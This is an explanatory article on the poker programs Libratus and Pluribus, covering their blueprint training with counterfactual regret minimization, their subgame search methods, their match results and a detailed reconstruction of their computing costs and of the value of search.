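# Training and search compute behind the poker AIs Libratus and Pluribus

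## How Libratus and Pluribus play poker

Libratus and Pluribus are programs that play no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, built both. In January 2017 Libratus became the first program to beat leading specialists at the two-player game, playing against four of them, and in 2019 Pluribus became the first to beat professionals at the six-player game.

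Each program computes its strategy in two stages. Before the match, it plays a very large number of hands against itself to produce a *blueprint strategy*, an approximate plan for the whole game. During play, it runs a *search* to compute a better strategy for the current situation. The two programs divide the work between these stages differently because of what each stage has to compute.

### The game and its size

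Each player receives two private cards, and a round of betting follows. Five public cards are then dealt, the first three together and the other two one at a time, with another round of betting after each deal, for four rounds in all. On a turn, a player may fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet) or raise. "No-limit" means that a raise can be any whole-dollar amount from a set minimum up to everything the player has left. If more than one player remains after the last round, the best five-card hand wins the pot. Before each hand, two players post forced bets called the small blind and the big blind, which were $50 and $100 in the versions that both programs played. Stacks were $20,000 each in the two-player game and $10,000 each in the six-player game. Researchers measure win rates in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand), so 10 mbb/hand is one big blind per 100 hands.

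Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, counted 6.4 × 10^161 decision points in this two-player game. Each decision point is a distinct combination of the acting player's own cards, the public cards and the betting so far. The number is so large mostly because players can bet any amount. With blinds of $1 and $2 and stacks of $400, which is still 200 big blinds, the count falls to 1.4 × 10^48. Two-player limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of every raise, has only about 10^14, and researchers had essentially solved it by 2015.

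Solving a two-player game of this kind means finding a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* gives the example of Rock-Paper-Scissors, where the equilibrium is to pick each option at random a third of the time. An opponent can then do no better than tie on average. Likewise, in two-player poker, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, provided the players alternate seats.

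Real strategies fall short of equilibrium. A strategy's *exploitability* is how much more it loses than an equilibrium strategy when each faces an opponent who knows it and responds perfectly. Always playing Rock has an exploitability of one point per round, because the opponent can always play Paper.

With six players, an equilibrium strategy no longer offers this protection. If each player works out an equilibrium separately, the resulting strategies may not form an equilibrium together. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed for Pluribus to beat strong humans consistently in practice rather than to play an equilibrium.

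### Training the blueprint

No computer could store a strategy with 10^161 entries, so both programs train on an *abstraction*, a smaller game that treats similar situations as identical. One way to shrink the game is to allow fewer bet sizes, since a bet of $101 differs little from a bet of $100. Libratus's blueprint mostly considers bets that are simple fractions or multiples of the pot. Pluribus's blueprint considers between one and 14 raise sizes, depending on the situation.

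The rest comes from sorting hands into groups called *buckets*. In the paper that introduced Libratus, Brown and Sandholm (2017) kept all hands separate in the first two betting rounds. They grouped the 55 million possible hands in the third round into 2.5 million buckets and the 2.4 billion in the fourth into 1.25 million. Pluribus's blueprint is far coarser. It has 200 buckets in each round after the first, according to *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019), so each second-round bucket covers 6,434 distinct hands on average.

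*Counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR) then computes a strategy for the smaller game through self-play. All players start by acting at random. The algorithm simulates a hand, goes back to each decision one player made, and calculates what every other available action would have earned. An action's *regret* grows by what that action would have earned minus what the player's current mix of actions earned on average. Next time, the player chooses among the actions with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to their regret.

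*Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*, a set of thesis slides by Brown, gives a simple example of a strategy update. A player has three actions, worth 0, 1 and −1,000,000, and at first picks each a third of the time, for an average result of −333,333. Subtracting this average from the value of each action gives regrets of 333,333, 333,334 and −666,667. The player therefore next picks the first two actions about half the time each and never picks the third.

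After one update, the algorithm stops choosing the disastrous action, but it takes much longer to settle between the actions with payoffs of 0 and 1, because the huge regrets from the first iteration dwarf a difference of one. According to Brown, a common version of the algorithm needs 471,407 iterations before it always picks the best action. Giving later iterations more weight, with iteration *t* weighted by *t*, reduces the number to 970. Pluribus uses this weighting in the early part of its training.

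In a two-player game, the average of the strategies from all of CFR's iterations approaches a Nash equilibrium of the game CFR runs on. That game is the abstraction, so the resulting strategy can be far from an equilibrium of the full game. In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) solved an abstraction 0.02% of the size of a simplified hold'em game. Against a perfect opponent, one player's resulting strategy would lose 112 mbb/hand, while perfect play from the same seat would lose only 37. Yet the abstraction gave a close estimate of the loss under perfect play, at 35 mbb/hand. So a coarse blueprint can play badly and still estimate fairly well what a situation is worth, and search depends on those estimates.

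### Why hidden cards make search hard

Unlike a chess program, a poker program cannot start its search from the current position and ignore every line of play that did not happen. Brown and Sandholm explain why with a game they call Coin Toss. A coin lands Heads or Tails with equal probability, and only Player 1 sees it. Player 1 can sell the coin, which ends the game, or play on, which makes Player 2 guess how it landed. Player 1's winnings, which are Player 2's losses, are as follows.

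| Coin | Player 1 sells | Player 1 plays, Player 2 guesses Heads | Player 1 plays, Player 2 guesses Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | $0.50 | −$1 | $1 |
| Tails | −$0.50 | $1 | −$1 |

If Player 2 guesses Heads with probability *q*, playing on earns Player 1 an average of 1 − 2*q* with a Heads coin and 2*q* − 1 with a Tails coin. Player 1 will compare these amounts with the sale prices.

If *q* is below 1/4, playing a Heads coin earns more than $0.50, while Player 1 can still get rid of a Tails coin for a loss of $0.50. On average Player 1 comes out ahead. If *q* is above 1/4, Player 1 sells Heads coins for $0.50 and plays Tails coins, which now lose less than $0.50 or even make money, and again comes out ahead. In both cases the average profit in dollars is exactly the distance between *q* and 1/4: $0.25 if Player 2 always guesses Tails, $0.75 if Player 2 always guesses Heads. It vanishes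 only at *q* = 1/4. Player 2 cannot push it below zero, since Player 1 can always sell and break even, so the optimal strategy is 25% Heads and 75% Tails. (One sentence in the supplement to the Libratus paper swaps these percentages, but the arithmetic just before it gives 25% Heads.)

If the sale prices are swapped, so that selling a Heads coin costs Player 1 $0.50 and selling a Tails coin earns $0.50, the same calculation shows that Player 2 should guess Heads 75% of the time and Tails 25%, even though the rules and payoffs for guessing are unchanged. Player 2 guesses only when Player 1 has declined to sell, so the best strategy depends on the price of a sale that did not happen. A poker program that considered only the rest of the current hand would miss this kind of information.

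### Safe, unsafe and nested solving

In poker, a *subgame* is the rest of the game from some publicly known situation, including every hidden hand the players might hold. In *unsafe* subgame solving, the obvious approach, the program assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far, infers from this how likely each hidden hand is, and computes the best strategy from there.

Brown and Sandholm try this search on Coin Toss with a deliberately poor blueprint, in which Player 1 plays on with three quarters of Heads coins and half of Tails coins. A coin still in play is then Heads 60% of the time, so the search has Player 2 guess Heads every time. Player 1 can then sell every Heads coin and play every Tails coin, for an average of $0.75. This leaves Player 2 worse off than before the search, because Player 1 could have averaged at most $0.50 against Player 2's original blueprint strategy.

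*Safe* subgame solving lets the opponent, with each hidden hand, decline to enter the subgame and take the blueprint's value for that hand instead. In the example, that value is $0 for a Heads coin and $0.50 for a Tails coin. Always guessing Heads fails, because the opponent would opt out with Heads and enter with Tails to collect $1. The solver has to find a strategy under which the opponent doesn't gain by entering with any hidden hand. Guessing Heads between 50% and 75% of the time, and Tails otherwise, meets this condition and holds Player 1 to an average of between $0.25 and $0.50. This is no worse than the blueprint, which is all that safety guarantees, but it is still some way from the optimum.

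Libratus relaxes the method in two ways. Older versions set the opt-out at the most the opponent could win against the blueprint, which made play too cautious. Libratus instead uses an estimate of what the hand is worth when both sides play well. If the estimates are off by at most Δ, exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest level that any change inside the subgames could reach. Libratus also raises the opt-out value for hands that the opponent could hold only after an earlier mistake, such as playing on with a Heads coin that would have sold for $0.50. In Coin Toss, this extends the permitted range down to 25% Heads, the optimal mix.

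Unsafe solving needs less stored information than safe solving. It also did better in some small test games, though in another it raised exploitability almost tenfold. Libratus uses unsafe solving once, when it first reaches the third betting round, and safe solving after that. Storing the values for a safe search at that first point would have made the blueprint about 50 times larger.

The opponent's bets prompt the later searches. Suppose the opponent bets $150 and the abstraction contains only $100 and $200. Earlier programs rounded the bet to a nearby size and responded to that size, so opponents could exploit them by finding bets that the rounding handled badly. Libratus instead builds a new subgame that contains the actual $150 bet and solves it during the hand. The opt-out is now the best result the opponent could have had from an action already in the abstraction. Libratus repeats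 the procedure after each further bet or raise, which is why the method is called *nested* subgame solving.

### When each program searches

In the first two betting rounds, Libratus normally follows its blueprint, which is most detailed for those rounds. If an opponent bets an amount that isn't in the blueprint, Libratus rounds it to a nearby amount that is. From the third betting round onward, it searches, always to the end of the hand.

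Pluribus has a much cruder blueprint than Libratus and starts searching earlier in the hand. It always searches from the second betting round onward. In the first round, it searches only if an opponent's raise is more than $100 away from every size in the blueprint and no more than four players remain. Some of its searches stop before the end of the hand because six-player subgames are so large. It uses a modified form of unsafe solving that starts each search from the beginning of the current betting round, in case opponents have changed strategy since then. Before acting, Pluribus also computes what it would do with every hand it could be holding, because its bets could otherwise give its cards away.

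During the 2017 match, Libratus also had a *self-improver*, which ran mostly overnight. It worked on the first betting round, where Libratus still rounded opponents' bets to a size in its abstraction and the professionals were probing with unusual sizes. Each evening the program selected three bet sizes to add. One was the size the opponents had used most that day, and the other two filled the gaps where their bets had fallen most often and farthest from any size in the abstraction. Libratus then computed responses to these sizes and added them to its strategy.

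The most-used bet size mattered little because the humans changed their sizes almost daily. The gap-filling responses were important, and by the end Libratus was using them in roughly half of all hands. They would work against anyone and did not target the habits of these four opponents. They amounted to extra training on situations chosen from the day's play.

### The match results

Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, who divided $200,000 according to their results. It won by 147 mbb/hand, or 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, and beat each of the four individually. The organisers paired the humans and dealt the cards one partner held against Libratus to Libratus in its match against the other, so that neither side got systematically better cards. Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.0002, assuming the hands are independent.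 The hands were not strictly independent, because both sides adapted during the match, but such a wide margin over so many hands leaves little doubt about the result.

The statistical evidence that Pluribus beats professionals is weaker than for Libratus. Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13, and won by 47.7 mbb/hand with a standard error of 25.0. The p-value was 0.028 on a one-tailed test, but a conventional two-sided 95% interval would run from about −1 to 97 mbb/hand, which just includes zero. In a separate experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. The copies won by 32.7 mbb/hand overall, with a standard error of 14.9 and a p-value of 0.014, but only the result against Elias was statistically significant on its own.

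All of these Pluribus figures are chip counts adjusted with AIVAT, a technique for removing some of the luck from a result. Because the probabilities of each deal and of each of Pluribus's randomised choices are known, AIVAT can estimate how much better or worse the actual outcome was than the average of the possible ones, and subtract the difference. Poor estimates make the result less precise but do not bias it. *AIVAT* (2016) reports a threefold cut in the standard deviation, enough to reach the same statistical significance with a tenth of the hands.

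Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, report that without the AIVAT correction, Pluribus's result against five humans was a loss of 70 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 88. With an error that large, the raw figure fits a winning player about as well as a losing one. Judging by the two standard errors, the raw result would have needed about 124,000 hands to be as precise as AIVAT was with 10,000.

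Kim and Sandholm also warn that anyone who picks the value estimates after seeing the hands can produce whatever result they like. Using the Pluribus data, they made every player look like an overwhelming winner and then an overwhelming loser. They know of no published use of AIVAT in which the estimates were picked this way, and they call the original Pluribus results correct, though Sandholm also co-wrote the Pluribus paper.

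## How much computing the two systems used

Published figures for Libratus range from 3 million to 25 million core-hours, while the usual figure for Pluribus is 12,400. A core-hour is one processor core running, or reserved, for one hour. A total can include the final training run, earlier exploratory runs, the search during play, and reserved cores that sat idle. The largest Libratus figure includes all of these, while the Pluribus figure covers a single training run.

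### Libratus: 3, 12, 15 or 25 million core-hours

Libratus ran on Bridges, a supercomputer at the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center. It used between 200 and 600 of the machine's nodes, which are separate computers joined by a network. Each node had 28 cores, but Libratus used only 14 of them because access to memory limited its speed more than arithmetic did. In the supplement to the Libratus paper, Brown and Sandholm report a total of about 12 million core-hours, counting only the cores in use. Roughly 3 million went to blueprint strategies, 1.5 million to search during the match and 1.5 million to the self-improver. They don't break down the remaining 6 million or so, but they say that some of the total went to exploratory experiments.

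Brown and Sandholm add that counting the idle cores would double these figures. *Libratus*, their short conference paper from the same year, gives a total of about 25 million core hours, and its breakdown suggests that this total does include the idle cores.

| Millions of core-hours | Supplement | Conference paper |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint strategies | 3 | 6 |
| Search during the match | 1.5 | 3 |
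| Self-improver | 1.5 | 3 |
| Exploratory experiments and evaluation | about 6 (the remainder) | 13 |
| Total | 12 | 25 |

The conference paper does not state that its totals include idle cores, but the first three figures are exactly double those in the supplement. Its breakdown also accounts for the missing 6 million core-hours, since about half of Libratus's computing was used for experiments and evaluation. An article in Communications of the ACM describes the 25 million core-hours as computation during play and overnight, but search and the self-improver together account for only 6 million of them.

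The often-repeated figure of 15 million core-hours dates from 11 January 2017, the day the match began. Spice (2017) reported in a university press release, *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"*, that Libratus had used about that many to calculate its strategy. Feldman (2017), in *Bridges Supercomputer Used to Build AI Model for Beating Humans at Poker*, attributed the number to Sandholm and added that Bridges would keep refining the strategy during the tournament. Campus Technology (2017) also treated it as a running total.

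None of these accounts explains what the 15 million includes. It can't be a count of working cores alone, because that count was only 12 million even after the match. A count that includes idle cores fits better. Counted that way, the blueprints and experiments came to 19 million, but some of the experiments may have run after 11 January. This is an inference, and the 15 million may have been a rough estimate.

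Accounts differ on how many cores Libratus used during play for a similar reason. It used 50 nodes for each game, with 700 working cores in total, or 1,400 including idle ones. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) gives 1,400. Brown's thesis slides give 1,200, which matches neither count, without explanation.

Each of the four professionals could play two copies of Libratus at once, so the match needed 400 nodes for search. The self-improver used another 196 nodes by day, for a total of 596, and 588 at night. This is why Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reports that Libratus used about 600 of Bridges's 846 nodes throughout the competition.

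### Pluribus: 12,400 core-hours and $144

Brown and Sandholm trained the Pluribus blueprint on a 64-core server for eight days, which is 12,288 core-hours (64 cores × 8 days × 24 hours). The reported figure of 12,400 core-hours corresponds to a run of eight days and just under two hours.

The $144 is the authors' estimate of what this run would have cost at the prices of cloud "spot instances", spare machines that providers rent out at a discount and can take back at short notice. The run actually took place on one of Bridges's large-memory nodes. Facebook AI (2019), where Brown worked by then, described the cost as less than $150 at typical cloud rates.

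The estimate covers only the blueprint, not search during play, testing or earlier versions of the program. Brown and Sandholm chose the blueprint's raise sizes based on which sizes those earlier versions had used. They published no total for the whole project, so there is no Pluribus figure to compare with Libratus's 12 million.

The fair comparison is between the two systems' blueprints, which took 3 million core-hours for Libratus and 12,400 for Pluribus, a ratio of about 240. Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Life Isn’t Chess—Times Six* and Carnegie Mellon's 2019 announcement both compare 15 million core-hours with 12,400, a ratio of about 1,200. That probably compares much of Libratus's development with one run of Pluribus. Even the ratio of 240 is not quite like for like, since the 3 million core-hours produced several blueprints, which Libratus switched between depending on which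 player acted first and how the humans opened the betting.

Comparing dollar costs also exaggerates the difference in computing, because the two estimates use different rates. Brown puts the cost of training Libratus at about $100,000, or 3.3 cents per core-hour, while the Pluribus estimate uses about 1.2 cents. The quoted prices differ by a factor of about 700, but at the Pluribus rate, Libratus's blueprints would have cost only about $35,000.

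### Converting core-hours to operations

Researchers usually measure neural network training in floating-point operations, but Brown and Sandholm report only core-hours for their poker programs. Converting core-hours to operations gives little more than an upper bound. Carnegie Mellon University puts the total speed of Bridges at 1.35 petaflops, or 1.35 × 10^15 operations per second. Divided evenly among 846 nodes of 28 cores, that is 57 billion operations per second per core. At that speed, Libratus's blueprints would have taken about 6 × 10^20 operations and Pluribus's about 2.5 × 10^18.

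The real numbers are probably much lower. They could easily be a tenth as large, and perhaps a hundredth. The speed of the whole machine probably includes its graphics processors, which neither program used. More importantly, processors reach their top speed only when they have a steady supply of data, and Libratus left half its cores idle because memory could not keep up. Pluribus stored its regrets as integers, so some of its arithmetic used no floating-point operations. Core-hours are a more reliable measure for these two programs, though a cruder one.

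### The cost of search per hand

Libratus had 1.5 million core-hours reserved for search over 120,000 hands, or 12.5 core-hours per hand. It spent an average of 13.0 seconds per hand computing, which on 700 cores is only about 2.5 core-hours.

The cores must therefore have spent about four fifths of the time waiting. The humans averaged between 16 and 22 seconds per hand and could take breaks whenever they liked. The total also implies that the search nodes were available for about 13 hours each match day, but Spice gives the hours of play as 11 a.m. to around 7 p.m.

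When six copies of Pluribus play one another, a hand takes 20 seconds on average, including the decisions of all six. One copy running on 28 cores can use at most about 0.16 core-hours in that time. If the copies took turns computing, each used about 0.03 core-hours on average.

Pluribus may have used more computing per hand against humans, because an unusual bet can trigger an extra search. A search takes between 1 and 33 seconds, and the longest uses about 0.26 core-hours. The professionals played about 180 hands an hour when they had four tables open. At that rate, Pluribus reserved about 0.6 core-hours per hand if each table had its own node, or about 0.16 if one node served all four. Either figure is a small fraction of the 12.5 core-hours per hand that Libratus reserved.

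Libratus used between 16 and 100 times as much computing time as Pluribus to search during a hand. It used 240 times as much for training, so Pluribus relies more heavily on search relative to its training. Training Pluribus's blueprint took as much computing time as searching during between 80,000 and 480,000 hands, compared with about 1.2 million hands for Libratus.

### Why the cost fell

Libratus searched to the end of the hand. This required too much computation before the third betting round, so Libratus needed a detailed blueprint for the first two rounds. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) notes that the blueprint took millions of core-hours and terabytes of memory. Searching to the end of the hand is even harder with six players, because the size of a subgame grows exponentially with the number of players.

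A chess program searches only some number of moves ahead, then estimates the value of each position it has reached. This goes wrong in poker because the value of a situation depends on the strategy that led to it. Suppose Player 1 in Rock-Paper-Scissors chooses first, in secret, and searches only one move ahead. If Player 1 assumes that Player 2 will pick each option a third of the time, then Rock, Paper and Scissors all have a value of zero. Always playing Rock therefore looks as good as any other strategy, but Player 2 can beat it by switching to Paper.

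*Depth-limited search* solves this by letting players change strategy at the point where the search stops. In Pluribus, each player still in the hand chooses among four *continuation strategies* for the rest of it. One is the blueprint, and the others are versions of the blueprint biased toward folding, calling or raising. To make a biased version, Pluribus multiplies the probability of the favoured action by five and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 100%. If the blueprint folds 25% of the time, calls 50% and raises 25%, the version biased toward folding folds 62.5%, calls 25% and raises 12.5%. (Carnegie Mellon's announcement mentions five continuation strategies, but the paper and its supplement both give four.)

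Each player chooses one of the four strategies, or a mix of them, without seeing the others' choices. A player must make the same choice in all situations that player can't tell apart. Pluribus estimates the outcome by simulating the rest of the hand, and CFR computes the choices along with the rest of the subgame. An unbalanced strategy now does badly because opponents can choose a continuation that exploits it.

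Such a small number of options is enough partly because players choose separately in each situation they can distinguish. With ten options in each of 100 such situations, an opponent has 10^100 combined strategies. Brown and colleagues tested the method on a two-player game that ends after the second betting round and is small enough for exploitability to be measured exactly. The program had to respond to a bet that was missing from its abstraction. Search with one continuation strategy did worse than rounding the bet to a nearby size, but search with 16 did almost as well as if the abstraction had contained the bet from the start. Searching to the end of the game would have given a slightly better strategy but required a subgame about 10,000 times larger.

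Pluribus stops a first-round search at the end of that round. If more than two players enter the second round, a search in that round stops at the start of the third round or after the second raise, whichever comes first. All other searches run to the end of the hand. To keep its subgames small, Pluribus also considers no more than six raise sizes at any decision and groups hands into 500 buckets for each later round. Its modified unsafe search skips hands that a player would already have folded, which makes the search about four times faster.

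Brown and Sandholm call depth-limited search the most important improvement and estimate, without having measured it, that it reduced the computing and memory needed by "probably at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. The estimate concerns what six-player poker would have required without the technique, so it need not match the 240-fold fall from Libratus to Pluribus. Brown's later claim that search was worth a 100,000-fold larger model is a separate one about how much search improves play.

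DeepStack, an earlier two-player program, also limited the depth of its searches, but it estimated values with a neural network. Training that network took over a million core-hours because it required solving huge numbers of subgames in advance. Continuation strategies require only a blueprint and some simple variations on it.

Pluribus's training algorithm was faster too. During the first 400 minutes, it scaled down all the accumulated regrets every ten minutes, so those from the first ten minutes kept only 1/41 of their original weight. Brown and Sandholm suspect that this made training about three times faster. After 200 minutes, the algorithm also began pruning, which meant skipping actions with very negative regret in 95% of iterations, unless they came in the last betting round or ended the hand. Libratus had already used a form of pruning that tripled its training speed. Brown and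 Sandholm suspect that the changes they made for Pluribus doubled the speed again.

If both estimates are right, the faster algorithm accounts for a factor of about six, leaving a factor of 40. Most of that probably comes from Pluribus's coarser blueprint, which needs fine detail only in the first round because Pluribus searches from the second onward. Pluribus encountered about 414 million betting sequences in training. With 200 buckets per round, that makes roughly 80 billion entries, compared with about a trillion decision points in Libratus's abstraction.

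Pluribus's developers also kept the blueprint small so that a compressed copy would fit on a machine with 128 GB of memory during play. They expected a finer blueprint to play better, and they could have produced one by spending more than the $144 this one cost.

Pluribus and Libratus played different games, so it is hard to tell how much playing strength was lost by using less computing for Pluribus. Modicum, which Brown and colleagues built in 2018, allows a more direct comparison because it played the same two-player game as Libratus. Its blueprint took 700 core-hours to compute, and it ran on a 4-core processor with 16 GB of memory. It averaged 20 seconds per hand, or about 0.02 core-hours. Brown and colleagues put its computing and memory at less than 0.1% of what Libratus used.

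Modicum beat two champion programs that did no search. It won by 6 ± 5 mbb/hand against Baby Tartanian8, whose strategy had taken about 2 million core-hours to compute, and by 11 ± 9 against Slumbot, whose strategy had taken 250,000. (The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.) Modicum needed its continuation strategies to beat Baby Tartanian8. When it used a single fixed value at each stopping point instead, it lost by 10 ± 8. But Libratus had beaten Baby Tartanian8 by 63 ± 28, and Brown and colleagues accept that Modicum is probably the weaker program. At least some of Libratus's extra computing probably made it stronger.

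## How much training a poker search was worth

A *compute-equivalent gain* expresses the value of search as the factor by which a model or its training would have to grow to produce the same improvement. If a program with search plays as well as a version without search that is ten times its size, the gain is 10.

In *AI Won't Plateau*, a TED talk recorded in October 2024, Brown described experiments in which a program thought for "just 20 seconds in a hand of poker". According to subtitles published by VoiceTube, a language-learning site, he said this gave "the same boost in performance as scaling up the model by 100,000x" combined with "training it for 100,000 times longer". The "model" here is the blueprint strategy. Brown at first thought the result was a bug.

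Brown and Sandholm's published measurements directly support a gain of about 100-fold. The 100,000-fold figure probably comes from extending a trend in one of their test games far beyond the sizes they tried.

### Claudico's defeat in 2015

Brown traces the experiments to the defeat of Claudico, a two-player program that Brown, Sandholm and Sam Ganzfried built at Carnegie Mellon. In April and May 2015, Claudico played 80,000 hands against Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk, and lost by 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands, or 91.6 mbb/hand. Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, calls this a relatively decisive win for the humans, although it was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at 95%.

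In the talk, Brown says that Claudico had trained on almost a trillion hands but took about 10 milliseconds over every decision, however difficult, while the professionals stopped to think. The 10 milliseconds can only describe the first three betting rounds, because in the last round Claudico searched in real time, using unsafe solving to work out the rest of the hand. Polk told Ganzfried that this search was the strongest part of Claudico's play.

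Those rounds were also where Claudico had no good answer to unusual bets. It rounded each one at random to one of the two nearest sizes in its abstraction. For a bet *x* between sizes *A* and *B*, all measured as fractions of the pot, the probability of rounding down to *A* was

(*B* − *x*)(1 + *A*) / ((*B* − *A*)(1 + *x*)).

If the nearest options were no bet and a quarter of the pot, Claudico treated a bet of a fifth of the pot as no bet one time in six, and from then on it had the wrong pot size. In one hand it had put in about half of its 20,000 chips and needed only a 25% chance of winning to justify a call, but it folded because it was following a strategy for a situation in which it had put in about 7,000. The search in the last round started from the correct pot size, but by then Claudico might already have folded. Polk considered such errors its biggest weakness.

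Lack of training does not explain Claudico's loss. Sandholm estimated that it used 2 to 3 million core-hours, according to Feldman. That is consistent with Ganzfried's description of 961 cores running for several months, since three months would be about 2.1 million core-hours. Libratus's blueprints took a similar amount, about 3 million, yet Libratus beat a team that again included Kim and Les by 147 mbb/hand. Some of the improvement probably came from Libratus's faster training algorithm and its overnight self-improver, so comparing the two matches doesn't isolate the effect of search.

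### Reconstructing the figure

Brown did not explain in the talk where the 100,000 came from. His slides for a 2026 Stanford lecture, *RL for LLMs*, show a chart of scaling in a "medium-sized poker game" and credit it to the 2017 paper on safe and nested subgame solving. The figures in that paper give roughly the right number, but the calculation below is a reconstruction, not Brown's own.

Brown and Sandholm used simplified games in which they could measure exploitability exactly. In the largest, Turn Hold'em, play ends after the third betting round. They sorted the hands in that round into 200, 2,000 or 20,000 buckets, computed a blueprint for each version, and measured its exploitability with and without a search at the start of that round.

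Their best search method was the relaxed form of safe solving later built into Libratus, with an added allowance for errors in the blueprint's estimates of what each hand is worth. Suppose the blueprint values two of the opponent's hands at 1 and 10. One strategy would hold them to 0.99 and 9.99, and another to 1.01 and 0. A strict safety rule rejects the second because 1.01 is above 1, even though the second is almost certainly better. Allowing for errors in the estimates lets the search choose it.

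| Buckets | Exploitability without search (mbb/hand) | Exploitability with search (mbb/hand) | Extrapolated gain | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 684.6 | 113.3 | 180,000 | 276,000 |
| 2,000 | 465.1 | 83.2 | 110,000 | 28,000 |
| 20,000 | 345.5 | 70.7 | 44,000 | 2,800 |

Without search, 100 times as many buckets cut exploitability roughly in half, which is a factor of 1.41 for each tenfold increase. With only 200 buckets, search cut it to a sixth. If the trend continued, the number of tenfold increases needed to match this would be

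log(684.6 / 113.3) / log(1.41) ≈ 5.3,

and 10^5.3 is about 180,000. The same calculation gives 110,000 from 2,000 buckets and 44,000 from 20,000, so Brown's round number falls within the range.

Brown says in the talk that the poker models grew 100 times larger over the first three years of doctoral work. The blueprints in the table also span a factor of 100 in size, and the smallest with search did far better than the largest without it.

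### Where the extrapolation breaks down

The largest blueprint in the test had 20,000 buckets, but a 180,000-fold gain from 200 buckets implies a blueprint with 36 million. Turn Hold'em has only about 55 million distinct situations in the third round for each sequence of bets. A blueprint with a separate bucket for each situation would lose nothing by grouping hands, and with enough training its exploitability would approach zero. Extrapolating the trend to that blueprint, however, still gives an exploitability of more than 100 mbb/hand.

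Exploitability must therefore fall faster than the trend as the buckets become very fine. The blueprint also can't grow further once every situation has its own bucket, and the last column of the table shows the resulting limit on the gain. From 2,000 buckets, the gain can be at most a factor of 28,000, so the extrapolated 110,000 is impossible. The estimate from 200 buckets is below its limit, but it assumes 36 million buckets for 55 million situations, or only about 1.5 situations per bucket, so the true gain is almost certainly smaller than this estimate.

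The estimate is also very sensitive to the slope of the trend. Exploitability fell by a factor of 1.47 between 200 and 2,000 buckets, but by only 1.35 between 2,000 and 20,000. If the first rate held throughout, the gain from 200 buckets would be about 45,000-fold. If the second rate held beyond 20,000 buckets, the gain would be about 560,000-fold, which is twice the possible maximum.

Brown and Sandholm's two other test games both end after the second betting round, and the large version allows more actions than the small one. The blueprints had 200, 2,000 or 30,000 buckets. In both games, search with the 200-bucket blueprint gave an exploitability between those of the 2,000- and 30,000-bucket blueprints without search, so the blueprint size equivalent to search can be estimated without extrapolation.

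| Game, with 200 buckets | Exploitability without search (mbb/hand) | Exploitability with search (mbb/hand) | Reduction | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Flop Hold'em | 88.7 | 9.6 | 9.3 times | about 140 |
| Large Flop Hold'em | 283.7 | 49.1 | 5.8 times | about 110 |
| Turn Hold'em | 684.6 | 113.3 | 6.0 times | 180,000 (extrapolated) |

Search reduced exploitability by almost the same factor in Large Flop Hold'em as in Turn Hold'em, but the compute-equivalent gains differ by a factor of more than 1,000. This is because adding buckets to the blueprint helped much less in Turn Hold'em. Between 2,000 and 30,000 buckets, a tenfold increase cut exploitability by a factor of about 1.4 there, compared with more than three in the flop games. A huge compute-equivalent gain can therefore occur because extra buckets help very little, even when search is not unusually effective.

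In all three games, search with 200 buckets was worth at least a hundredfold increase in blueprint size. The full game is much larger than Turn Hold'em, so the gain there could be greater, but the full game is too large for the same exact measurement.

The gain also depends on the search method. In Turn Hold'em, the older, more cautious form of safe search reduced exploitability only from 684.6 to 454.9, about the same improvement as using 12 times as many buckets. Unsafe search did nearly as well as the best method in that game, at 130.4, but in Large Flop Hold'em with 30,000 buckets it raised exploitability from the blueprint's 41.4 to 396.8.

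The figure is also hard to read as a statement about training, because buckets measure the size of a strategy rather than the computing that produced it. With 100,000 times as many buckets, training would need roughly 100,000 times as many simulated hands to visit each one as often, but a better algorithm could reduce the computing needed. The amount of computing done in 20 seconds also depends on the hardware. It is 3.9 core-hours on the 700 working cores that Libratus used for each game, and 0.02 core-hours on the four cores of Modicum, the small program from 2018.

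The bucket comparison understates the value of search in one respect, because it leaves out unusual bets. Brown and Sandholm tested these separately in a flop game. One player could bet three quarters of the pot, a size missing from the other player's abstraction. Rounding the bet with Claudico's formula left the other player exploitable for 1,465 mbb/hand. The best nested search reduced this to 119 mbb/hand. More buckets would not have helped, because every hand already had its own bucket.

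### Results against other programs

Exploitability measures how much a strategy loses to a perfect opponent, but real opponents are weaker. Before the 2017 match, Brown and Sandholm tested versions of Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, their 2016 champion program, which did no search.

| Version of Libratus | Result against Baby Tartanian8 (mbb/hand, with 95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −8 ± 15 |
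| Blueprint with adjustments such as removing rare actions in the last two rounds | 18 ± 21 |
| Nested search, limited to bet sizes in Baby Tartanian8's abstraction | 59 ± 28 |
| Search as used in the match | 63 ± 28 |

Search improved the result by 71 mbb/hand over the plain blueprint, with a margin of error of about 32 if the two tests were independent. The improvement over the adjusted blueprint was 45 ± 35 mbb/hand. Both improvements are large for the field, since Baby Tartanian8 had beaten the next two strongest programs by only 12 and 24 mbb/hand.

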